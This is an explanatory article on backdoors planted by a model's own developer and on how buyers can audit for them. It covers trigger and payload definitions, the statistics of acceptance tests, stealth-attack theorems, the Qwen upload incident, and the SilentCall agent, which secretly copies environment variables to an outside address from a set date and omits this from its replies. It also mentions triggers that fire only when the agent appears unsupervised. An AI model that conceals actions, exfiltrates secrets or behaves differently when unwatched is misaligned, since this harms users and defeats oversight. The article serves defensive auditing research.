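# Backdoors planted by a model's developer outside published test coverage, and how to audit for them

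## What a developer's backdoor is and who is asked to accept the model

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that someone deliberately builds in and that appears only under a particular condition. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. Researchers studied backdoors first in image classifiers and later in language models, and many of them call a backdoor a "Trojan". An outsider can plant one by tampering with training data, but a backdoor planted by the model's developer is worse for whoever has to accept or reject the model, because the developer also supplies most of the evidence for that decision.

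Suppose a coding assistant writes sound programs except when a request names one particular bank, in which case it adds a security hole. The bank's name is the *trigger*, the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor. The security hole is the *payload*, what the model does once triggered. If testers send 200 requests that name the bank and find the hole in 190 of the resulting programs, the *attack success rate* is 190/200, or 95%. This rate covers only triggered inputs and doesn't measure how often the trigger appears in ordinary use, so a backdoor with a 95% attack success rate can remain in a model for years without any customer encountering it.

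The assistant consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. A *checkpoint* is a saved, fixed copy of them, such as the file that the developer uploads as "version 2". An auditor with *black-box* access can send requests to that checkpoint and read the programs it returns, as a customer of an online service can. An auditor with *white-box* access also has the file itself, and can read the weights and record the intermediate numbers (activations) that the model computes while processing the bank's name. Both terms describe what the auditor can see. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) specify this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* because other work on backdoors tends to use the terms for what the attacker can see.

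Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the trigger condition as a function T of four things: the current input, the environment (such as retrieved documents), stored memory, and the "harness" (the software that gives a model its tools and permissions). The system's actions follow a benign distribution when T = 0 and a malicious one when T = 1. The attacker wants the payload to appear reliably when T = 1, the model to stay useful when T = 0, and T to almost never equal 1 by accident. Besides a single phrase, a trigger can be a combination of two or three ordinary technical terms, a set of permissions, something that builds up over several turns of conversation, or a date. Researchers have built a date-triggered agent that passed 18 benchmarks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes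 an agent that delivers its payload only when cues in its surroundings suggest that no human is supervising it.

### The purchase

Suppose a hospital group has been running version 1 of a model for six months when the developer releases version 2. The group cannot study the new model from scratch, so a staff member reruns the published tests on which version 1 did well. The group will accept version 2 if no score falls more than one point below the old one. On a set of medical questions, version 1 scored 84.1% and version 2 scores 83.9%. The other scores change by similar amounts, so the group accepts version 2.

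That rule is a *regression acceptance test*. In software, a regression is something that used to work and has stopped working, and rerunning a fixed set of tests is a sensible way to catch it. The *published test coverage* is the set of inputs and conditions that publicly known tests exercise. The developer can read those tests as easily as the hospital can. If the trigger lies outside their coverage, version 2 can produce the same scores with or without a backdoor.

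Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar case in which a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on data it held back from training, and the accuracy is as good as the company promised. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. It could then sell these changes to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank ran its test correctly, but random spot-checks on typical applications don't show how the classifier behaves on inputs that hardly ever occur.

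Many organisations are in the hospital's position. In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a programme to find Trojans in AI models. According to its final report, by Reese and colleagues, TrojAI concentrated on examining models after training because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

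### What the developer controls

An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor in someone else's model usually has to tamper with its training data. Reese and colleagues describe a method that Will Pearce presented at a security conference in 2023. Large training datasets are spread across many web domains, and anyone who buys one that has expired can change what the next developer downloads from it. The attacker still cannot be sure the backdoor will work, because the developer may filter out the planted material, later training may erase its effect, and the attacker cannot test the finished model before release.

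A developer can try its backdoor as often as it likes and run the published tests before anyone else sees the checkpoint. Matsuoka credits the original developer with "unusually broad capability" because it controls the training, the checkpoints, the evaluation and the provenance (the record of where the model came from).

A developer can also plant a backdoor without changing the training data. Microsoft researchers have shown that small changes to a model's weights, with no retraining, can make an agent execute an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They call the technique Lazarus (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). An auditor could read every training example and not find this kind of backdoor, because the examples played no part in creating it.

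A subtler way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the random numbers that training usually starts from, which a seed determines. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed such backdoors for two simple kinds of network without changing the data or the training algorithm. They proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find the backdoor. Their constructions cover small textbook networks, not language models, but they show that a clean dataset and an honest training script aren't enough to rule out a backdoor planted by the developer.

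Unlike someone who poisons a web page, the developer also writes the documentation that an auditor reads first and often picks the benchmarks for the release announcement. The hospital reruns those same benchmarks.

### Faults that resemble a backdoor

Bad behaviour on a rare input may be an ordinary bug rather than a deliberately planted backdoor. The TrojAI teams found that models develop what they call "natural" Trojans, wrong shortcuts learned from the training data without any attacker, such as a fixed association between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger, and Reese and colleagues accept that this blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. An auditor often cannot tell a bug from a backdoor by outputs alone, because the difference lies in what the developer knew and intended.

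A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model past its safety training, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The developer does not want this weakness, and anyone may find it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or a database, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, class this as a deliberate attack, separate from ordinary unreliability. It can work on a model with no backdoor because, as Matsuoka notes, the attacker supplies the malicious policy at run time. With a backdoor, the bad behaviour is already in the weights and the input only triggers it.

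The adversarial example is the concept closest to a backdoor. It is an input with a very slight alteration that makes a model give the wrong answer, and honestly trained classifiers have such inputs too. In the loan story, a doctored application is an adversarial example if the classifier would have judged the original correctly. A backdoor adds a key. As Goldwasser and colleagues define it, the key's holder can take any input and any desired output and efficiently compute a nearby input that produces that output, while everyone else has to search for one.

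A hidden condition can also be benign. Reese and colleagues describe BackdoorAlign, a defence against customers who try to remove a model's safety training. It trains the model to associate a secret prompt with safe answers, and the operator adds that prompt to each request without showing it to the user. A buyer would still want to know about it before accepting the checkpoint.

### Company, employee or republisher

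Who could have planted something in version 2 matters to the hospital, because the answer decides which evidence it can still trust.

The company's documents can't establish whether it deliberately planted a backdoor, because the people who would normally catch an odd training run may have ordered it.

A rogue employee has a harder job because the change has to get past colleagues, code review and access logs, and an auditor can still use any records the employee failed to falsify. There are few public cases. Most of the insider incidents that Reese and colleagues list, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, concern the alleged theft of code and trade secrets, which shows access but not tampering. The exception is ByteDance, where an intern sabotaged model training by manipulating code, according to a Chinese news source cited by Reuters. Little else is public about the incident, and the allegation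 is of sabotage rather than a hidden trigger, but it suggests that junior staff can have enough access to a training run to do harm.

A republisher releases weights that somebody else trained. It may first train them further or *quantize* them, which makes the model smaller by storing each weight less precisely. The buyer has an advantage here if the original checkpoint is still available, because it can serve as a *reference model*, a trusted model of the same origin to compare with the suspect one. But the buyer has to know which release is the original. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers used a lookalike name to lead people to a tampered model.

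Republishers were also behind the clearest recent cases of malicious releases. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones with a total of 2,428 downloads. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, two contained a Windows trojan (conventional malware, not a trojan in the AI sense) and the other three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. All five were offline on Hugging Face by 29 November, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service.

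These were attacks on real users, but they were not backdoors in trained weights. In the main campaign, the attacker put the malware at the end of the model file and later altered the chat template, the text pattern that wraps each user's message, so that the model would print the command to unpack the malware. Someone who inspected only the weights of those models would have missed the attack.

### How far the threat is demonstrated

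Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks on four levels. Level A is a mechanism that researchers built and measured under controlled conditions. Level B is suspicious behaviour in a real, unmodified release, with no proof of malice. Level C is a confirmed malicious artifact or a real compromise outside the laboratory, and level D is conjecture. Each grade applies to a single mechanism, so the malicious files on Hugging Face are level C evidence for malware in model packages but are not evidence about weights.

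There are many examples of backdoors in weights at level A, including Lazarus. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, is another, and covers how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. There are very few examples above level A. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not currently turning up in the wild, and that applying TrojAI's detection methods to models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is limited reassurance, because they also regard large language models as an unsolved problem for those methods, which could therefore easily miss a backdoor in one.

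Bengio and colleagues came to a similar view in February 2026. They define tampering as interference with a system's development that changes its behaviour in deployment, which covers both backdoors and "hidden objectives" that steer a model more generally. They judge that nobody has yet established whether tampering is feasible in practice, and they report that researchers disagree about the risk. Some expect that more capable models will be able to carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour, which will be hard to detect and could give an individual or a small group covert influence over powerful systems. Others believe that security measures will be enough to prevent tampering.

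As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a developer planting a backdoor in the weights of a released model. The nearest candidate is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 26 October the Canadian AI company Cohere, a competitor, published an account of an incident from its own testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short placeholder string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet access.

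Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". But Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought a training quirk more likely. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, and that the model had been on Hugging Face since August and had more than three million downloads.

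The definition above requires a trigger, and none has been found. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. The prompt alone was therefore probably not the trigger, although a condition elsewhere in the environment remains possible. Check Point, a security company, replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied, which fits a confused agent better than a fixed channel to one server. This evidence puts the incident at level B. Moving it higher would require a condition that reliably brings the upload back, or a record of somebody building it in.

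## How to read a passed acceptance test

The hospital's rule compares two averages. Suppose a published test has N questions, and let sᵢ(v) be the mark that version v of the model gets on question i: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The version's score is

S(v) = [s₁(v) + s₂(v) + … + s_N(v)] / N

and the hospital accepts version 2 if, on every test,

S(2) ≥ S(1) − m

where m is the margin, here one percentage point. On the medical questions 83.9% is more than 84.1% − 1, so version 2 passes.

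The score depends only on the answers to those N questions, but the hospital can still use it to estimate how the model does on others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the N questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, so the score estimates the model's average over that population. But even a perfect estimate of that average would be nearly useless for detecting a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of the population, a backdoor that ruins every triggered answer lowers the average by at most p. For a one-in-a-million trigger, that is 0.0001 of a percentage point. A backdoor could break a one-point margin by itself only if its trigger occurred in more than 1% of questions. The mathematical model in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) likewise allows a backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean inputs almost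 unchanged.

Comparisons with an earlier model matter to regulators as well as buyers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they are exempt if the model is "already proven comparably safe" or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that similar safety is judged partly by whether the models perform comparably on benchmarks. Matching scores can therefore help a developer avoid outside evaluators who might have looked for a trigger.

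### Random prompts and a rare trigger

Suppose the hospital goes beyond the published tests and draws n prompts at random from its own traffic. The developer doesn't know which prompts it drew, and the testers recognise the payload whenever it appears. This is the most favourable case for testing. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of the traffic, one prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

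1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one in a million prompts, a test of 20,000 independently drawn prompts has about a 2% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 3 million prompts, because the probability of missing a trigger with frequency p in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

The same arithmetic shows what a clean result means. Suppose the hospital runs 20,000 random prompts and sees no payload. If the true rate were 3 in 20,000, this would happen only 5% of the time. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 20,000 of the prompts its staff send trigger the payload. That finding is real but not very strong, because at a million requests a month, a rate just below the limit would still mean nearly 150 payloads.

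Real tests need more prompts because the payload may not appear every time the trigger does, and reviewers may overlook it. The formula should therefore use p multiplied by the attack success rate and by the share of payloads that reviewers notice. If the attack success rate is 95% and reviewers catch half the security holes in the resulting programs, the one-in-a-million trigger needs about 6.3 million prompts instead of 3 million.

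Few buyers can run millions of prompts, so it would be useful to extrapolate from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this for undesirable behaviour in general. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. The method suits faults that become gradually more likely as queries get closer to the kind that causes them. A backdoor with a sharply defined trigger may not show this gradual increase. Every query without the trigger would then look equally harmless, and the test results would give no basis for forecasting the backdoor.

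### When the developer has read the questions

None of this arithmetic, including the limit of 3 in 20,000, applies to a published test, because the questions weren't drawn at random from the hospital's traffic. A developer who has read all 20,000 questions can choose a trigger that appears in none of them, and the test will then never set off the backdoor, however often the hospital reruns it. Adding another 20 million questions wouldn't help if the developer could read them before choosing the trigger.

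A trigger's rarity in ordinary use is also limited reassurance, because the formula's p describes only honest users. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it whenever and as often as they like, or put it in a document that the model will read, even if it is a phrase no doctor would ever type. One appearance may be enough to cause harm. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn that a backdoor in a model that runs code or has access to a database could install viruses or delete data, and that people might mistake the incident for an ordinary hallucination.

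A date trigger works without anyone sending the model a special input. It never occurs during testing but can be present 100% of the time from the chosen date onwards, which is why the agent mentioned earlier could pass 18 benchmarks.

### Ten changed answers among 10,000

Suppose the developer was careless, and the backdoor makes ten answers wrong on a published test of 10,000 questions. If version 1 scored 90%, would the hospital notice the difference?

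It wouldn't notice from the average. Ten answers are 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the margin. They are also well within the uncertainty of the score, which Miller measures by the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the population average it estimates. For right-or-wrong marks with an average of s̄ over n questions, the formula is

√(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003

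or 0.3 points, three times the effect of the ten answers. If the questions come in groups, such as several about the same patient record, the true figure is larger. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

Comparing the two versions question by question is much more sensitive. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every question on which the versions get the same mark, and counts how many went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If the versions are equally good, each change is equally likely to go either way, so the probability that all ten changes go from right to wrong is 1 in 1,024. With that result, the hospital would have good reason to look at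 those ten answers. Kübler and colleagues used the test to confirm drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

But version 2 is a new model, and new models change many answers for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical case. After Qwen3-4B, a small language model, received a little extra training on medical exam questions, its accuracy on four other tasks rose by an average of just 0.05 points, yet 3.56% of answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. On a test of 10,000 questions, that would be 356 answers lost and 361 gained. If a backdoor spoils ten more, losses (b) rise to 366 while gains (c) stay at 361. Equally good versions would produce a result at least that unfavourable about 44% of the time, so McNemar's test would not flag the change.

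Studies of other kinds of update have found the same cancellation. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between quantized models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), an earlier study of quantization, usually found accuracy within 2% of the original's even though 5% or more of the answers had changed.

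Larger commercial models behave similarly. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions, 50 times each. It counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, although 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. These are ordinary updates with no suspected backdoor, so they give an idea of how much innocent change an auditor has to sort through.

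Question-by-question comparison is still worth doing, mainly because it produces a list of answers to investigate, which the 83.9% average does not. The hospital would have 366 questions that version 1 got right and version 2 got wrong, and a few people can read those answers in a day or two. They might notice ten that all mention the same bank, or all contain the same odd line of code, even though nothing shows up in the statistics.

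To get such a list, the hospital needs the individual answers, which published results rarely include. Singh examined 16 published claims that a quantized model was as good as its original. None came with the individual answers for the tasks in question, and none had stated a margin in advance. The hospital has stated its margin, but it also needs enough questions to show that the two versions are within it, because a small test can miss a real difference. Singh calculates that, at the rate of disagreement typical of quantized models on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, a two-point margin takes about 2,200 questions and a one-point margin about 8,700. That many questions would give the hospital good evidence about average performance, but no more evidence about a trigger outside the test.

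Some practical precautions follow from this work:

- Run version 1 against itself first. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the server groups requests differently, even with random sampling switched off. The number of answers that change between two runs of version 1 is the background against which to judge version 2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, and cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.
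- Ask each question several times. According to earlier research on small open models that Xu and Wu cite, asking only once missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where it hadn't. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller.
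- Mark both versions with the same software, and keep the raw answers. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, its score on a set of school mathematics problems went from 23.2% to 56.6%. A developer that supplies the marking script has a good deal of influence over the score.
- Keep the easy questions. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping those whose marks are unlikely to change, because they add cost and no information about a general decline. That is sensible for their purpose. For a backdoor audit, a sudden mistake on a question that version 1 always got right is one of the more interesting things a test can turn up.

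### Whether a secret test set helps

If the problem is that the developer knows the questions, the hospital could keep them secret by collecting 20,000 prompts from its own traffic and showing them to nobody outside. The earlier arithmetic would then be valid again, including the limit of 3 payloads in 20,000 prompts. This works best if the hospital runs the checkpoint on its own machines, because sending the prompts to the developer's servers discloses them, and they can no longer serve as a secret test for version 3.

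A secret set still leaves a large gap, as a line of mathematical work on "stealth attacks" shows. An attacker in this setting can edit an AI system but cannot see the owner's tests. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, define success as follows. The owner has a secret validation set V of at most M inputs and has recorded the original system's output on each. The attacker knows M but not the inputs. Let F be the original system, F* the edited one and u′ the trigger. The attack succeeds if

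|F(u) − F*(u)| ≤ ε for every u in V

|F(u′) − F*(u′)| ≥ Δ

No output on the secret set changes by more than ε, while the output on the trigger changes by at least Δ. Suppose the system scores loan applications from 0 to 1 and approves those above 0.5. With ε = 0.001 and Δ = 0.6, every application in the secret set stays within 0.001 of its old score, while the trigger application can go from 0.2 to 0.8, enough to be approved.

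This owner is much better off than the hospital because it checks each output separately, so gains and losses can't cancel out. It also has a perfect reference model, so there are no innocent changes to sort through.

### The geometry of a stealth attack

The first result on the attacker's chances came from Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They proved that an attack of this kind succeeds with probability at least

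1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ

where n is the number of dimensions in which the system represents its inputs and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches 1 − M·2⁻ⁿ.

Before a neural network makes a decision, it turns the input into a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the points for all inputs lie inside a ball of radius 1. The attacker picks a trigger point at random in the ball. The edited system behaves differently only on the trigger's side of a flat boundary. The closer the parameter γ is to 1, the closer the boundary is to the trigger point. The owner catches the attack only if one of the secret test inputs lies on the trigger's side.

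The trigger points that would put a given test input on the wrong side of the boundary all lie in a smaller ball, with a radius of at most 1/(2γ), or about one half when γ is close to 1. Halving the radius leaves a quarter of the area in two dimensions, an eighth of the volume in three, and 2⁻ⁿ of the volume in n dimensions. One test input therefore rules out only that fraction of the attacker's possible choices, and M inputs rule out at most M times as much.

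With n = 30 dimensions, M = 10,000 secret inputs and γ = 0.9, the attack succeeds with probability at least 99.98%. The owner would need 2³⁰ secret inputs, more than a billion, to bring that lower bound down to zero as γ approaches 1. With 200 dimensions, the owner would need about 10⁶⁰.

The theorem requires the attacker to draw the trigger point uniformly at random from the ball, and the owner's test set must not depend on the choice. There must also be a real input that the system represents by that point, or the attacker has nothing to send. In few dimensions, the bound guarantees nothing. With n = 10 and the same 10,000 inputs, M·2⁻ⁿ is nearly 10, so the bound is far below zero, though the attack may still succeed.

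The 2021 paper showed that an attacker can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as they like in any fixed number of dimensions, provided that they can find an input whose representation is close enough to the intended point. This includes systems with few dimensions, which had seemed reasonably safe. The trigger point sits near the surface of the ball with the boundary just behind it, so the boundary cuts off only a thin cap. As the cap gets thinner, the chance that any of M test inputs falls inside it shrinks towards zero, even in ten dimensions.

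In the ideal case, where the attacker hits the intended point exactly, the new lower bound is

1 − M·cₙ·(1 − g²)^((n−1)/2)/g

Here g is γ multiplied by the trigger point's distance from the centre, and cₙ depends only on n (about 0.13 for n = 10). With g = 0.99, an attack on the system with ten dimensions and 10,000 secret inputs succeeds with probability at least 99.997%. The 2020 formula gave no guarantee for this case. A thin cap can require larger weights in the edited part of the network, which an auditor with white-box access could look for.

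Real attackers miss the intended point by some distance, and Tyukin and colleagues calculated how much this matters for a system with 200 dimensions and 2,500 secret inputs. Their calculation also uses a theorem for secret inputs that are a random sample and not too tightly bunched. The error is relative to the distance from the attacker's starting point to the trigger point, and "none" means the formula gives no useful guarantee.

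| Attacker's error | Guaranteed success, any secret set | Guaranteed success, random and spread-out secret set |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 0.04% |
| 20% | none | 14.8% |
| 10% | none | 88.6% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The last column shows that if the owner draws the secret set at random, which is the natural choice, even an attacker with an error of 10% has a high chance of success.

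### Trials on image classifiers and language models

Tyukin and colleagues also tried the attack on small image classifiers. On a network that sorts colour photographs into ten classes, with a secret set of 1,000 images, 13 of 20 attacks left the results for every secret image unchanged, and the other seven affected at least one. The attacked part of the network represented each image by 128 numbers, but on average only about nine were nonzero. For nine dimensions, the 2020 formula would have given the attacker no guarantee of success, because 1,000 test images is more than 2⁹ = 512, yet most of the attacks worked. On a network that reads handwritten digits, with 2,475 secret images, all 20 attacks succeeded when the attacker added a unit to the network, and 17 of 20 succeeded when the attacker overwrote an existing one.

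The seven failures count in favour of secret tests. An attacker can check an attempt against a published test beforehand, but can't know in advance whether it will pass a secret one. A rogue employee might not risk their job on a one-in-three chance of discovery.

Language models differ from these classifiers because text comes in separate words, so an attacker can't adjust a trigger by tiny amounts as with the brightness of a pixel. In 2024 a group that included several of the same researchers proved similar results for edits to a language model that change its response to one chosen prompt. Sutton and colleagues showed that if the attacker picks the trigger at random from some collection, the chance that any particular test prompt sets it off is at most

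2^(−(1 + d)/2)

Here d is the "intrinsic dimension" of the collection, which measures how widely the model's internal representations of those triggers spread out and is typically much smaller than the number of values in each representation. If d were 39, the limit would be about one in a million for each test prompt and 1.9% for a secret set of 20,000 prompts. A companion theorem gives the same form of limit for a fixed trigger and random test prompts. In experiments on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, with the edit in the middle or later layers, almost no other prompt in the datasets set off the changed response.

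These theorems describe one family of edits, each tied to a specific trigger. A backdoor that responds to a whole topic is active on far more prompts, so a good secret test set is more likely to trigger it. The edits to language models also slightly changed predictions on other prompts, mostly because each edit overwrote an existing unit. A buyer who has the original checkpoint as a reference model could look for such changes, but if the edit were made in version 2 of a model, the buyer couldn't pick them out from the thousands of ordinary changes between versions.

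### What the researchers recommend

Tyukin and colleagues suggest making networks deeper and narrower, or compressing the internal representation, because extra dimensions help the attacker. They also suggest pruning, which removes units that contribute little. In the photograph classifier, the layer they examined had 128 units, and removing any one of 85 of them changed nothing on the secret set. An attacker can overwrite such a unit without anyone noticing. They also propose making the search for a precise trigger require more computation, although they concede that the known methods don't always stop a determined attacker.

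The paper's experiments give only modest support for reducing dimensions. Restricting the digit attacks to fewer dimensions lowered their success rates from 20 and 17 out of 20 to 10 and 8, but a different choice of trigger restored both rates.

These measures are also mostly for whoever designs the model. They make sense for an honest company that worries about a rogue employee. If the company is the attacker, it has no reason to build a narrower network or remove the spare units, and the hospital cannot make it do so. With the weights, the hospital could prune version 2 itself, but it would then have a different model to test and could not be sure that the pruning had removed the right units.

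The hospital can follow the last recommendation today by comparing the hash of its copy with the one the developer published. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The comparison can therefore reveal tampering by a republisher, by malware or by the hospital's own staff after the download, but not a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer computed the hash.

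## A tool-using agent that passed 18 benchmarks

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) played the part of a developer who publishes a model with a backdoor. They built the date-triggered agent described in the earlier sections, then tested four ways of finding its backdoor, three of which worked.

The researchers turned two public models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about four and eight billion weights), into agents that do routine software jobs. When the user asks for something, the agent issues a command (a *tool call*), the computer runs it, and the agent writes a reply. A system message at the start of each conversation states the date.

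If that date is before a chosen year, the agent issues only the command the job needs. From that year on, it adds a second command that copies the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, to an outside storage address. Its reply describes only the work the user asked for. The storage address did not exist, and the researchers attacked no real system.

For each size, they also trained a clean model with the same recipe and conversations but without the malicious examples. Comparing the two models, which buyers can almost never do, shows which changes come from the backdoor and which come from fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a general model into a specialised one.

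There were three backdoored versions at each size, two of which had gone through a further round of training. All six behaved much alike.

### What the backdoor did

The test used two copies of 1,000 requests that differed only in the year given in the system message. With the trigger year, the payload appeared on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests, depending on the model. With an earlier year, it appeared on zero to six of the 1,000. The paper calls the latter a false-positive rate, but "leak rate" is clearer because no detector is involved. The clean models never produced the payload.

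The backdoored agents also issued the right command for 88% to 90% of ordinary requests, about the same as the clean models. The original Qwen models did so for only 57% and 60%, so a buyer comparing the agent with the public model would have had a sound reason to choose the agent.

At temperature 0, where the model always gives its most likely output, none of the agent's replies mentioned the upload. When Pallakonda and colleagues put the same command and its result into a conversation with the original model, more than 90% of its replies mentioned it. The training therefore caused the agent's silence, and a user can't rely on an agent's own summary to find out what it did. In 95% to 97% of cases, the agent also issued the correct command alongside the payload, so the user still got the work they had asked for.

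If a model leaks the payload on six in 1,000 ordinary requests, an auditor who runs 500 such requests and reads the commands as well as the replies has about a 95% chance of finding it. But one of the six models did not leak at all in 1,000 requests.

### The benchmark scores

The 18 benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning, coding, common sense, tool use and safety. The table gives the average score and five individual scores, in per cent. "Backdoored" here means the version without the further round of training.

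| Test | 4B original | 4B clean | 4B backdoored | 8B original | 8B clean | 8B backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ | 87.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest | 77.7 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 42.4 | 28.7 | 25.5 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
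| HellaSwag | 65.6 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 |

Suppose the hospital treats the original Qwen model as version 1 and compares average scores. The larger backdoored model scores 0.1 points lower, well within the one-point margin, and passes. The smaller one drops 6.6 points and fails, but its clean twin drops 7.2 points and fails too. A buyer who rejected the smaller backdoored model on this evidence would have been right to reject it, but the lower score doesn't show that it has a backdoor.

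The hospital's actual rule is much stricter because it applies the margin to each test separately. The larger backdoored model scores more than a point below the original on 10 of the 18 tests, so the agent "passed 18 benchmarks" only when its scores are averaged. The hospital could not have identified the backdoor with this rule, though, because it would also have rejected the clean model, which fails five tests.

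The backdoored models' scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, may be a clue. They were lower than the clean models' scores at both sizes, by 10.7 and 4.7 points. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks, which is a little stronger than these numbers support. But they trained only one clean model per size, and the backdoored models had seen about twice as much training data, so the gap could come from the extra data or from chance. The backdoored models also scored higher on some other tests. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the smaller backdoored model scored 30.0% and the clean one 11.1%.

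### Why the safety tests did not help

Four of the 18 benchmarks seemed more likely to expose a backdoor because they concern honesty and safety, which a malicious model might lack. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias and stereotypes, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

An earlier study by the same group, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), had suggested that such tests might work. The group built a similar agent and found that its TruthfulQA score fell from 81% to 57%. They took this as a sign that training a model to deceive had damaged its general truthfulness, and proposed treating large drops on safety tests as an indicator of tampering. However, the study had no clean model for comparison.

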